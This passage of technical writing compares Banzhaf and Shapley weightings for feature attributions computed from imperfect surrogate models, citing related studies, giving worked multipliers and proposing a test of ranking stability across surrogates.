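Nobody seems to have tested the safety margin on feature attributions from an imperfect surrogate, so its relevance there is an inference. Diehl and Wilson list feature attribution as future work, and Witter and colleagues take $v$ as given and measure sampling error in their experiments. The closest evidence is a 2021 study by Karczmarz and colleagues, cited by Wang and Jia, which found Banzhaf values much more robust than Shapley values when numbers are stored at low precision.

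Banzhaf weights are nevertheless a plausible candidate for Kwon and Zou's simulation with 100 features, but WeightedSHAP did not include them. At $\rho = 0.6$, the exact formula multiplies the value of an unused feature by 0.18 under Banzhaf and 0.63 under Shapley. For a feature with coefficient 1, the multipliers are 1.17 and 1.60. Banzhaf thus removes most of the borrowed credit without relying on the single coalition of all other features, where any error in $v$ passes directly into the score.

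It would help much less with the surrogate's errors, because the theorem's advantage is greatest when errors differ from coalition to coalition, and most of the surrogate's error appeared to be common to many coalitions. A fixed surrogate would repeat the same errors in every run, so its ranking would be perfectly stable even if it were wrong. A useful test would train several surrogates on different rows, compare their rankings under each weighting, and use the exact formula to check whether the most stable ranking also has a low AUP.
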